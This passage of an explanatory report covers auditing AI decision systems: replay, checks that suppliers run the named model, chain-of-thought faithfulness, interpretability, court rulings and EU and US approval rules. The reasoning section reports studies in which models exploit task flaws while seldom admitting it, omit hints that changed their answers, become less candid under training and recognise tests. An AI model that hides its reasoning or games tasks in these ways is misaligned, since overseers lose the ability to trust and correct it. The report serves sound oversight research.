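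Without such a server, one near-tie between two tokens can change the rest of the answer. The auditor can avoid this problem by giving the model the recorded answer one token at a time and checking whether each next token was a likely choice. An early difference then does not affect the rest of the comparison.

None of this is possible if the model can no longer be run. Henry reports that METR could not run the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI told METR its own researchers could not either. It was a research model that OpenAI had not intended for production. The investigators could read what the agents had written but could not test whether changing a prompt changed the behaviour.

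### Did the supplier run the model it named?

An authority that buys access to a model over the internet sees the model's name but cannot hash its weights. The supplier might use a compressed version to save money, or load the wrong file by mistake.

The simplest check compares many answers from the supplier with many from a trusted copy of the model. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin applied a statistical test of this kind to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's original weights. The test works without the supplier's cooperation, but with about ten answers per prompt, its median detection rate across various alterations was only 77%.

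A test by Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025) is much more sensitive because the supplier and the auditor use the same seed, so the auditor's copy of the model makes the same random draws. When the supplier is honest, over 98% of the tokens are identical despite rounding differences. A model compressed to 4-bit numbers produces more and larger mismatches. After 300 tokens, the test's "area under the curve" was above 0.999, which means that if the auditor compared one honest answer with one from the compressed model, the compressed model's answer would look more suspicious over 99.9% of the time.

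The rate of false alarms is different from that figure and depends on where the auditor sets the threshold. If the threshold gave one false alarm in 1,000, an auditor who checked a million honest answers would get about 1,000 false alarms. A single alarm is therefore a reason to test further, not proof of fraud. The auditor can check a random sample instead of every answer. If a supplier secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of requests, 100 randomly chosen answers will include at least one from that model with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

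With TOPLOC, a method that Jack Min Ong and colleagues published in 2025, the supplier stores a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In their experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. There could still be rare errors that the experiments were too small to find.

Both these methods require the auditor to have the weights, and the supplier of a closed model is unlikely to give them to a benefits office. A testing laboratory that the supplier trusts could hold them instead. Alternatively, the supplier could provide a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that it used particular weights but doesn't reveal them. In 2024, the zkLLM system could produce one for a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes, which is too slow for routine use.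 Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists more recent progress on provable inference.

### Does written reasoning give the real cause?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log can store this text for auditors. But the text may not be faithful, meaning it may not mention what caused the answer. Researchers test this by asking the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, it was a cause, and the reasoning should mention it.

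On a benefit claim, the hint might be a note that a previous official suspected fraud. If the model recommends approval without the note and refusal with it, but its reasoning discusses only a missing payslip, an auditor who read the log would attribute the refusal to the missing payslip rather than the note.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of test with six types of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The team also trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them score points without doing the work. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

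Those models are old, but there is recent evidence that training can make reasoning less candid. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts fell by accident on the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the accompanying safety report, gives the results for this small run, which was not part of any production model:

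| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An auditor who searched the reasoning for admissions of shortcuts would have concluded that the model was improving. But if the last two rows describe the same kind of shortcut, the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less often.

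Developers can avoid that mistake, but other changes have a similar effect. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) describes two abilities that make written reasoning less informative. One is solving problems without writing anything down, which improves as models get better at predicting text and with some changes to their design. The other is controlling the content of the reasoning, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI's researchers call these imperfect measures but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Developers may also fail to notice such an ability. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over its reasoning, but the test that revealed this did not exist when Google released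 the model.

The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from testing models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Written reasoning is better evidence of how a model decided when the model cannot solve the problem without writing down intermediate steps, because those steps have to contain much of the real calculation. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor in tasks of this kind. But most benefit claims are easy for a current model, which could reach its recommendation before writing anything. For these claims, the reasoning may be only a plausible justification of an answer the model would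 have given anyway.

People's explanations are not reliable either. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. A claimant therefore can't be sure that an official's stated reason is the real one, although a hidden influence on one official's decisions affects far fewer cases than a hidden influence on a model's.

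### Reading the model's internal activity

An auditor could examine the model's calculations instead of its written reasoning. A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations, which interpretability researchers try to translate into terms people can understand.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a model. One copy turns a list of activations into a description in ordinary language. The other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so a description that leaves out something important tends to score badly.

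The team used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases where the model's activity indicated it was treating a conversation as a test, although its output did not mention this. This helps anyone who relies on test results, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in service. But the training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true. A description could help the second copy and still mislead a person, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

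*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) describes a system whose readings are easier to check. The system takes a pattern of activity inside a model and writes example texts that should produce it. Anyone with access to the model can run a text through it and measure how closely the resulting pattern matches the original. The texts activated 89% of a set of known internal features that the system had not seen in training. They also revealed hidden behaviours planted in a model more often than a search through existing text did. A match confirms that the text produces the pattern, but not that the pattern caused a particular refusal. To show that, a researcher would have to change the pattern and see whether the refusal disappeared.

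Asking the model about its own internal state would be simpler, but the evidence that models can report this accurately is poor. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated a year's worth of experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's activity and ask whether it detects anything. Factors other than introspection could explain much of the apparent success in models with public weights, and only developers can test the models that are the strongest candidates for introspection.

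Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a complete explanation of how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on safety work that could produce results within 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. An authority can therefore treat a reading of internal activity as a lead to investigate, but should not give it as the reason in a refusal letter.

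Vision networks have had their own tools for longer, such as the heat maps that helped factory workers find defects. But in 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers and found that some heat-map methods still produced much the same picture. Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects and revealed little about what the network had learned. A heat map can still show a worker where to look, but an accident investigator should first check that the method's maps change when the weights are randomised.

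### Changing one fact and running the model again

Auditors can learn something about what caused a decision by changing the input and rerunning the model, without looking inside it. Suppose a model refuses a claimant who had three employers last year, and its written reasoning cites a missing payslip. The auditor adds the payslip, and the model still refuses. The auditor then removes the payslip and changes three employers to one, and the model recommends approval. The number of employers changed the outcome, although the written reasoning didn't mention it.

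An engineer can do the same with an image by painting out the runway. If the network still reports a runway, it must be relying on something else, such as the approach lights.

The auditor must be able to rerun the model for this kind of test, which is the best reason for an operator to archive it. Like a regression test, it works better on a deterministic system, because any change in the output then comes from the change being tested. But the test finds only the causes an auditor thinks to try, and it may miss facts that matter only in combination. An unrealistic change can also give misleading results. For example, a photograph with a grey patch in place of the runway is unlike anything in the network's training data.

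### What two courts wanted to know

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a claim for an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. She asked the company that made the assessment how it had reached this result. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

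The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the company could tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs her interests against the company's.

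A federal court in Texas decided the American case in 2017. Houston's school district had rated its teachers using scores that a software company, SAS, calculated from pupils' test results, and had used low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS did not disclose its program even to the district, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores from the limited information available.

The court rejected some of the teachers' constitutional claims but allowed them to go to trial on the claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. A district must tell a teacher facing dismissal the reason in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it. These teachers had no meaningful way to check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly. The court added that SAS could keep its secrets, but the proper remedy would then be to stop the district from using the scores in dismissals.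 The case settled before trial later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. The ruling is therefore one trial court's view and is not binding nationwide.

A log without reasons would fail the European test, because a customer would find a weights hash, a prompt and a seed even harder to understand than the formula that the court considered insufficient. But with the same log and the archived model, the company could do the calculation the court suggested. It could rerun the customer's file with different data and tell her, for example, that the result would have been positive if she had had no unpaid bills.

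The same log would do much more to address the Houston teachers' complaint, provided their expert could use it. The expert could check the input test results, run the program and confirm the score. A log that only the district or SAS could open would not help the teachers. Even an exact replay would not show whether the formula was a fair measure of teaching. The court did not require the district to prove that it was, and it rejected the teachers' argument that using the scores was irrational.

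Some lawyers would say that the model's real reasons do not matter, which is convincing where the rules leave no discretion. A court reviewing a refusal normally asks whether the facts and the law support the reasons in the letter, not what the official was thinking. If the claimant's savings are above the limit, the refusal is lawful whatever made the model flag the file. The argument is less convincing when the authority has a choice, such as whom to investigate, because a respectable reason can then conceal an unlawful one. If a model picked out people with foreign names for fraud checks, the checks could find some irregularity in many of their files, and each letter would look sound on its own. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues more generally that AI which nobody can monitor undermines legal accountability, and that developers should not give up scrutability for greater capability.

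### Records at the UK Ministry of Defence

In both cases, the people concerned at least knew that an algorithm was involved. In November 2026, a freedom of information request revealed that the UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents. According to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026), the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information.

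The finding concerns documents, not weapons, and the lack of a central register does not mean that staff check badly or that individual teams keep no records. Many organisations probably work the same way. But policy documents can influence what the armed forces buy and how they use it, and an invented fact in one document can be copied into others. If someone discovered that a particular model often invented a certain kind of figure, the ministry could not use a central record to find the documents that might contain one. It would have to ask its staff, who may not remember or may have moved on. A line in each document's file giving the model, the date and the name of the person who checked the text would take almost no effort to add and would be enough to start the search.

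## Who can accredit an AI system, and does approval survive an update?

Someone who knows which model wrote a document still has to find out whether anyone approved that model for the job and what they checked. Certifiers, laboratories, security officials and commanders all approve AI systems in some sense, but few measure how often the model is wrong. Most approvals also apply to the system as it was on a particular day, and suppliers often replace language models within a year or two.

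### A defence supplier's certificate

In May 2026, BSI announced that it had certified Accelleo, a British company that supplies AI to the defence sector, under the standard ISO/IEC 42001. According to BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026), the auditors assessed the company's governance, risk management and project delivery. The certificate covers Accelleo's advisory services, the AI technologies it supplies and its computing infrastructure in the UK.

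ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work. A certified company has to assess the risks of its AI, make named people responsible for them, and correct failures. Auditors review documents and interview staff but do not run the models on test cases. Two companies could therefore hold the same certificate even if one's aircraft classifier is wrong once in 1,000 times and the other's once in ten, provided each measures its errors and follows its own procedures.

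Accelleo's head of information security, James Hannam, says in the announcement that assurance in defence "cannot rely on a single standard". BSI, which sells these audits, says Accelleo is helping to set "the benchmark for trusted AI". An audit of management cannot support that claim on its own, but it is still useful to a buyer, because a company with no procedure for investigating errors will probably repeat them.

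A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, such as the competence of their auditors. A national accreditation body can use it to examine a certifier. The certifier then examines the company, which is the only one of the three to examine the model.

| Approval | Who gives it | What it covers | What the buyer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | How an organisation manages its AI | How often a particular model is wrong |
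| Product certificate | A certification body or regulator | One product, checked against one standard | Whether the product suits the buyer's conditions |
| Laboratory accreditation | A national accreditation body | A laboratory's competence in certain tests | Whether the product passed them |
| Authority to operate | An official of the agency that uses the system | Security risk | Whether the answers are right |
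| Military accreditation | The official responsible for the use | Fitness for one stated purpose | Whether it suits any other purpose |

The American military's rules on simulations separate verification, validation and accreditation. In verification, engineers check that the developers built what they had specified. In validation, they check whether the simulation matches the real world closely enough for its intended use. An official then accredits it for that use.

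A learned classifier can go through the same steps. Engineers might verify that the right weights are on the right computer and validate the classifier on recordings of known aircraft. A commander might then accept it for defending one base. A commander at another base, where different aircraft fly, could reuse the verification but would need new validation. If the developers tested the classifier in a simulator, someone also has to accredit the simulator for that purpose.

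### Which systems need an outside assessor in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it or putting it into service. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. For some systems, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) must take part. The table combines the procedures in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the July 2026 amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

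| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Model that helps decide benefit claims | The provider |
| Face recognition, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Face recognition otherwise | A notified body |
| AI in a medical device | Whoever medical device law requires, using the AI Act's requirements as well |
| AI in a machine | Whoever the Machinery Regulation requires |
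| AI in an aircraft | The aviation authority |
| System used only for defence | Nobody under the Act |

Most high-risk systems in public administration fall under the first row. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and providers must assess their own systems in seven of them, including education, public benefits, migration and the courts. The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition. An authority that develops its own benefits model is also its provider, so it checks its own quality management and documentation, and no outsider has to review the model before it is used on claimants.

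Self-assessment is cheap and quick, and the assessors know the system well. But an authority with a budget to meet has a reason to overlook bad results, as happened with Robodebt. The European Commission can extend compulsory outside assessment to the seven areas without a new law. It would have to consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

The exclusion for defence and national security does not cover systems that also have civilian uses. A company that sells the same face recognition system to an army and a civilian airport has to comply with the Act for the airport. Armed forces otherwise rely on their own officials, as under the British policy JSP 936.

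The European Union's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because the standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. Other older systems are exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

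### Machines whose behaviour evolves

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that always need an outside assessment. Two of them concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", one covering separate safety components and the other covering machines with such functions built in.

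On a plain reading, a frozen model is in neither category because it does not evolve. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* interprets the phrase more broadly and says it may include pre-trained models that adapt their behaviour during operation. Intertek, a testing company, would gain work from that reading, but a cautious manufacturer can't ignore it until the authorities settle the question.

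Whether the model evolves may not matter much for a camera that stops a robot arm. Devices that detect people are on a second list. Manufacturers can assess their own products on this list only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, according to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the Commission's expert group on machinery. Until such a standard covers learned detection, the manufacturer needs a notified body either way.

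The July amendments also exempted machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For up to a year and a half, notified bodies will assess learned safety functions without those more detailed requirements.

### Notified bodies and standards so far

Member states have been slow to set up the system. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 had designated both the authorities that appoint notified bodies and those that supervise the market, according to the Future of Life Institute. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, said in May that designation under the AI Act might not begin until early 2027. If so, no body has a full designation yet. Team-NB expects bottlenecks before the 2028 deadline. In October 2025 it had already warned of a shortage, Taylor (2025) reported in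 *Euro Roundup*.

The final amendments, which came after Team-NB's statement in May, reduce this problem for some products. A notified body for medical devices may assess the AI in them if national authorities have already checked its independence and competence, and it has until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. Bodies must also apply for particular types of AI, with separate codes for systems that process images, text or structured data, for generative AI, and for emerging technologies such as agents. A body that is competent to assess a camera network may therefore lack the authority to assess a language model.

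Only one harmonised standard is ready. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, but only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it. The Commission published the reference to EN 18286, on quality management, on 14 October 2026, according to IBF Solutions, a company that sells product safety software.

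EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, compliance with it is not evidence that a particular model is accurate. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says that the standard, which CEN-CENELEC wrote, "changes everything".

Standards closer to the product are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May 2026. According to their catalogue entries, *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, is expected in January 2027, and *prEN 18229-1*, which includes logging, in May 2027. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from the European AI committee and 35 in development, but most of the published ones do not give a presumption of conformity. A provider assessing a benefits model in 2027 may have only a few months between the publication of the last standards and the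 December deadline.

### Authority to operate in the United States

American agencies need an authority to operate before they can use an information system. Staff first decide how much harm a leak, a false record or an outage could do, and choose security measures to match. An assessor checks those measures, such as login controls and encryption. A senior official then weighs the remaining risk and grants or refuses the authorisation. Agencies traditionally repeated this process about every three years and after major changes.

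That schedule suits software that changes rarely. For teams that release new versions every week, the Department of Defense introduced a continuous authority to operate in 2022. The team must monitor its security measures continuously, be able to respond to attacks as they happen, and build software through an approved process that checks each component. The official then approves the team's way of working instead of each release, and can withdraw the approval if the monitoring shows a problem.

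Through the FedRAMP programme, cloud services can get a security authorisation that many agencies reuse. The military adds its own impact levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and level 6 covers secret information. Language models have mostly entered government through these routes.

| Date | Approval or launch |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Microsoft announces that its service for OpenAI's models has approval for all US classification levels |
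| June 2025 | Amazon announces FedRAMP High and level 4 and 5 approval for two Claude models and two Llama models |
| December 2025 | The Pentagon opens GenAI.mil, a level 5 service that starts with Google's Gemini, to about three million people |
| February 2026 | OpenAI announces that ChatGPT will join GenAI.mil |

These approvals are good evidence that a soldier can enter a sensitive document without sending it to an unprotected server, but not that the model will summarise the document correctly. Inventing a figure is not a security breach, and the official who signed the approval did not have to know how often the model does it.

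Military accreditation for a specific purpose would fill that gap, but three million people will use the assistant for everything from leave requests to intelligence summaries, and no single test covers all of that. A unit that wants to rely on the assistant for one consequential task has to define the task and test the model on it, even though the assistant already has permission to run.

### One benefits system, four updates

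A hypothetical authority uses a language model to read benefit claims and recommend decisions to officials. Before approval, staff tested the model on 3,000 files and found no errors, enough to claim an error rate below one in 1,000. They also measured how many planted mistakes the officials caught, and showed that they could replay any decision exactly. In the two years after approval, the system changes four times.

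| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Error rates, officials' catch rate, replay of new cases, training data records | Payment limits, log design, rule that turns refusals into referrals |
| The authority fine-tunes the model | Error rates, especially for small groups; the test set too, if its files went into the training | The same fixed checks, and records of the original training |
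| Someone rewrites the prompt | Error rates and tests of how wording affects decisions | The model's identity and the proof that the server is deterministic |
| The operator buys new processors | Exact replay and the proof for the old configuration | Error rates, after a comparison of the two machines |

When the supplier brings out a new model, a better score on public benchmarks does not restore the lost evidence, because a model that is better on average can still do worse on payslips. The officials also have to be tested again, because they learned to recognise the old model's mistakes and may miss new ones.

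**The fine-tune.** Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, specialised collection of examples, in this case recent claims. An improvement in the average can hide damage to a small group:

| Errors | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 claimants with steady wages | 90 | 55 |
| 500 claimants with irregular wages | 10 | 25 |
| All 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 80 (0.8%) |

The authority could truthfully report a 20% fall in errors even though the error rate for people with irregular wages has risen from 2% to 5%. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a similar case in recruitment, where routine retraining on recent applications changes how well the system performs for different demographic groups. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

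Changes to the prompt are the easiest to overlook, because the model's weights and their hash stay the same. A certificate for the model would still be accurate, but the system's recommendations could be quite different. Zhang and colleagues found that even moving an answer from the start of the response to the end can change it. An employee who improves the instructions may not realise that the test results no longer apply.

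New processors usually change only how calculations are rounded, so nearly all recommendations should stay the same. The authority still has to keep some of the old hardware to replay earlier runs exactly.

Staff can avoid much of the retesting by running the same files through both versions. If 40 of 10,000 recommendations change, the error rate across the 10,000 files cannot have risen by more than 0.4 percentage points, and staff only have to read the 40 that changed. This works well for new processors and small changes to the prompt. It saves less work when a new model changes thousands of recommendations.

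The comparison also weakens the original claim slightly. If none of 3,000 recommendations changes, the true share of changed recommendations could still be one in 1,000. An authority that had shown an error rate below one in 1,000 could then claim only a rate below about two in 1,000 until it tests the new version on more files.

### When the law requires a new assessment

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The requirement applies whether the provider sells the changed system again or the same customer keeps using it.

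The definition does not settle the four cases. According to CERRE, replacing the underlying model may or may not meet the definition, depending on what the provider anticipated. CERRE raises the same question about retraining and settings that customers can adjust, such as the score a job applicant needs to reach the shortlist. The Commission is preparing guidelines, and CERRE recommends that they list changes that do and do not meet the definition.

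The European Commission's *Recital 128* lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Read literally, this could mean a full reassessment after a technical change that alters three recommendations in 10,000, while a new prompt that alters 300 gets less attention because it looks like routine editing. Measuring the share of decisions that change would be a better way to decide when to reassess than looking at the type of change, at least where the provider has good test files.

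A new assessment need not repeat tests for aspects of a product that the change does not affect, according to general EU guidance on product rules cited by CERRE. For a benefits model, the provider would also carry out the assessment itself, so it would be less of a burden, and offer less protection, than the term "new assessment" suggests.

The organisation that makes a substantial modification becomes the new provider. An authority that buys a tool for sorting letters and starts using it to judge claims therefore takes on the provider's duties. The July amendments require the original supplier to help with documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing, but a supplier is exempt if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Authorities that build on a general chatbot should check for such a clause before they start.

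### Change plans agreed in advance

A provider can avoid some reassessments by submitting a plan for future changes at the start. The assessor then approves both the system and the method for changing it. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers must describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their effects.

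A plan for the benefits system might contain these rules:

- The authority may retrain the model every three months on recent claims of the same kind.
- Each version must make no errors on 3,000 new files, nor on another 3,000 from claimants with irregular wages.
- Staff compare each version with the one originally approved, as well as with the last one.
- If officials suddenly start to overrule the model more often, the operator restores the previous version within an hour.
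- A new supplier model, a new source of data or another type of benefit requires a new assessment.

The third rule prevents small declines from adding up. If a plan allowed each version's error rate to be 0.1 percentage points higher than the last, ten updates could raise it by one percentage point while each stayed within the limit.

The AI Act explicitly exempts changes planned in this way for systems that keep learning in service, and its definition of substantial modification could also allow other planned changes. National law can be stricter. For example, the French limit on algorithms that revise their own rules would still apply.

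Providers can choose how much a plan covers. A narrow plan leads to frequent reassessments, while one that allowed any model "at least as good" would leave the assessor with little to assess. The tests in the plan therefore matter more than the list of permitted changes.

Even a careful plan can miss effects on other systems. CERRE gives the example of a hospital with four AI systems from different suppliers. The first estimates how risky an operation would be for a patient. The second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetics, and the third uses it to decide how soon to raise an alarm on the ward. The fourth uses the third system's output to help allocate beds.

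Suppose the first supplier improves its estimates for elderly patients, as its plan allows, and one woman moves from high to low risk. The ward system raises an alarm when a high-risk patient's blood oxygen falls below 94%, but for low-risk patients it waits until 90%. It will now react later to her, even though nobody has changed it. Each supplier has complied with its own approval, and CERRE notes that it is unclear who should be responsible for the combination. At the least, the first supplier's plan should require it to notify everyone who uses its estimates, and the hospital should test the four systems together.

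### Sixteen months and twenty-five years

Anthropic released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. A year later, Amazon announced that this version had been approved, but Anthropic had already released Claude 4 by then. Anthropic retired the first version from its own service in October 2025. Amazon sets its own retirement dates, so government customers did not necessarily lose access then, but the approval came near the end of the model's commercial life.

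An airliner may fly for 25 years, outlasting about 19 such models in succession. No aircraft maker could repeat a certification project that often. The problem is much smaller for the runway camera, because the manufacturer owns the weights and can keep them indefinitely. But chip makers stop producing old processors, so even a model that never changes may need new evidence several times during the aircraft's life.

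A factory has similar problems over the 15 or 20 years of a production line, but it can buy spare controllers at the start. It can also stop the line for a few days, fit a new processor and repeat the tests with dummies in the robot's cell. A benefits authority that rents a model has the least control. It could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, but it would then have to find and fix security flaws itself.

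The Pentagon wants to move in the other direction. One of its January 2026 memoranda calls for the latest models to be available within 30 days of their public release. That leaves time for some serious testing. If reviewing a file takes half an hour, nine or ten people could check 3,000 files in a month, provided the files and the right answers were ready beforehand. But a month is far too short to log 300,000 flight hours or to find out how an enemy might deceive a new target classifier.

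### Slow approval or free updating?

People who want faster updates point out that a system keeps its faults while a fix awaits re-approval. If a benefits model wrongly refuses 20 people a week and re-approval takes 26 weeks, 520 people are wrongly refused, even if engineers had a fix ready on the first day. A security flaw can become more dangerous during the wait as attackers learn about it.

Their opponents reply that if a system can change freely, its certificate soon describes a version nobody uses. A test of version 1 in January is weak evidence about version 4 in June, and a buyer who sees the certificate cannot know that. Updates also introduce faults. If one hurried update in ten causes 200 wrongful refusals a week, and the authority takes four weeks to notice, each update adds an average of 80 wrongful refusals.

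| | Wrongful refusals expected |
|---|---|
| Wait 26 weeks to fix the known fault | 520 |
| Fix it after a two-week check | 40 + 80 = 120 |
| Make six routine updates in the same period | 6 × 80 = 480 |

On these figures, the urgent repair is clearly worth the risk. The six routine updates do almost as much harm as leaving the fault in place, and would be justified only if they prevented at least 480 other errors. It is therefore a mistake to approve all changes at the same speed. An authority can allow a small repair after a short test and a comparison with the old version, but require a new model to pass the full set of tests first. It also needs to be able to switch the system off and have officials make the decisions while engineers work on a serious fault.

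Engineers can also design a system so that fewer approvals depend on the model, as with the Gripen's flight-critical systems and the robot's distance monitor. Approval of these fixed parts survives every model update as long as the parts and the conditions they were designed for do not change, but the evidence about the model's ordinary performance still lapses with each update.

The EU's transitional rules give some providers a reason not to update their systems. If a company puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant improvement, even one that reduces errors, ends the exemption. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, but a private company could keep using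 an old version for much longer.
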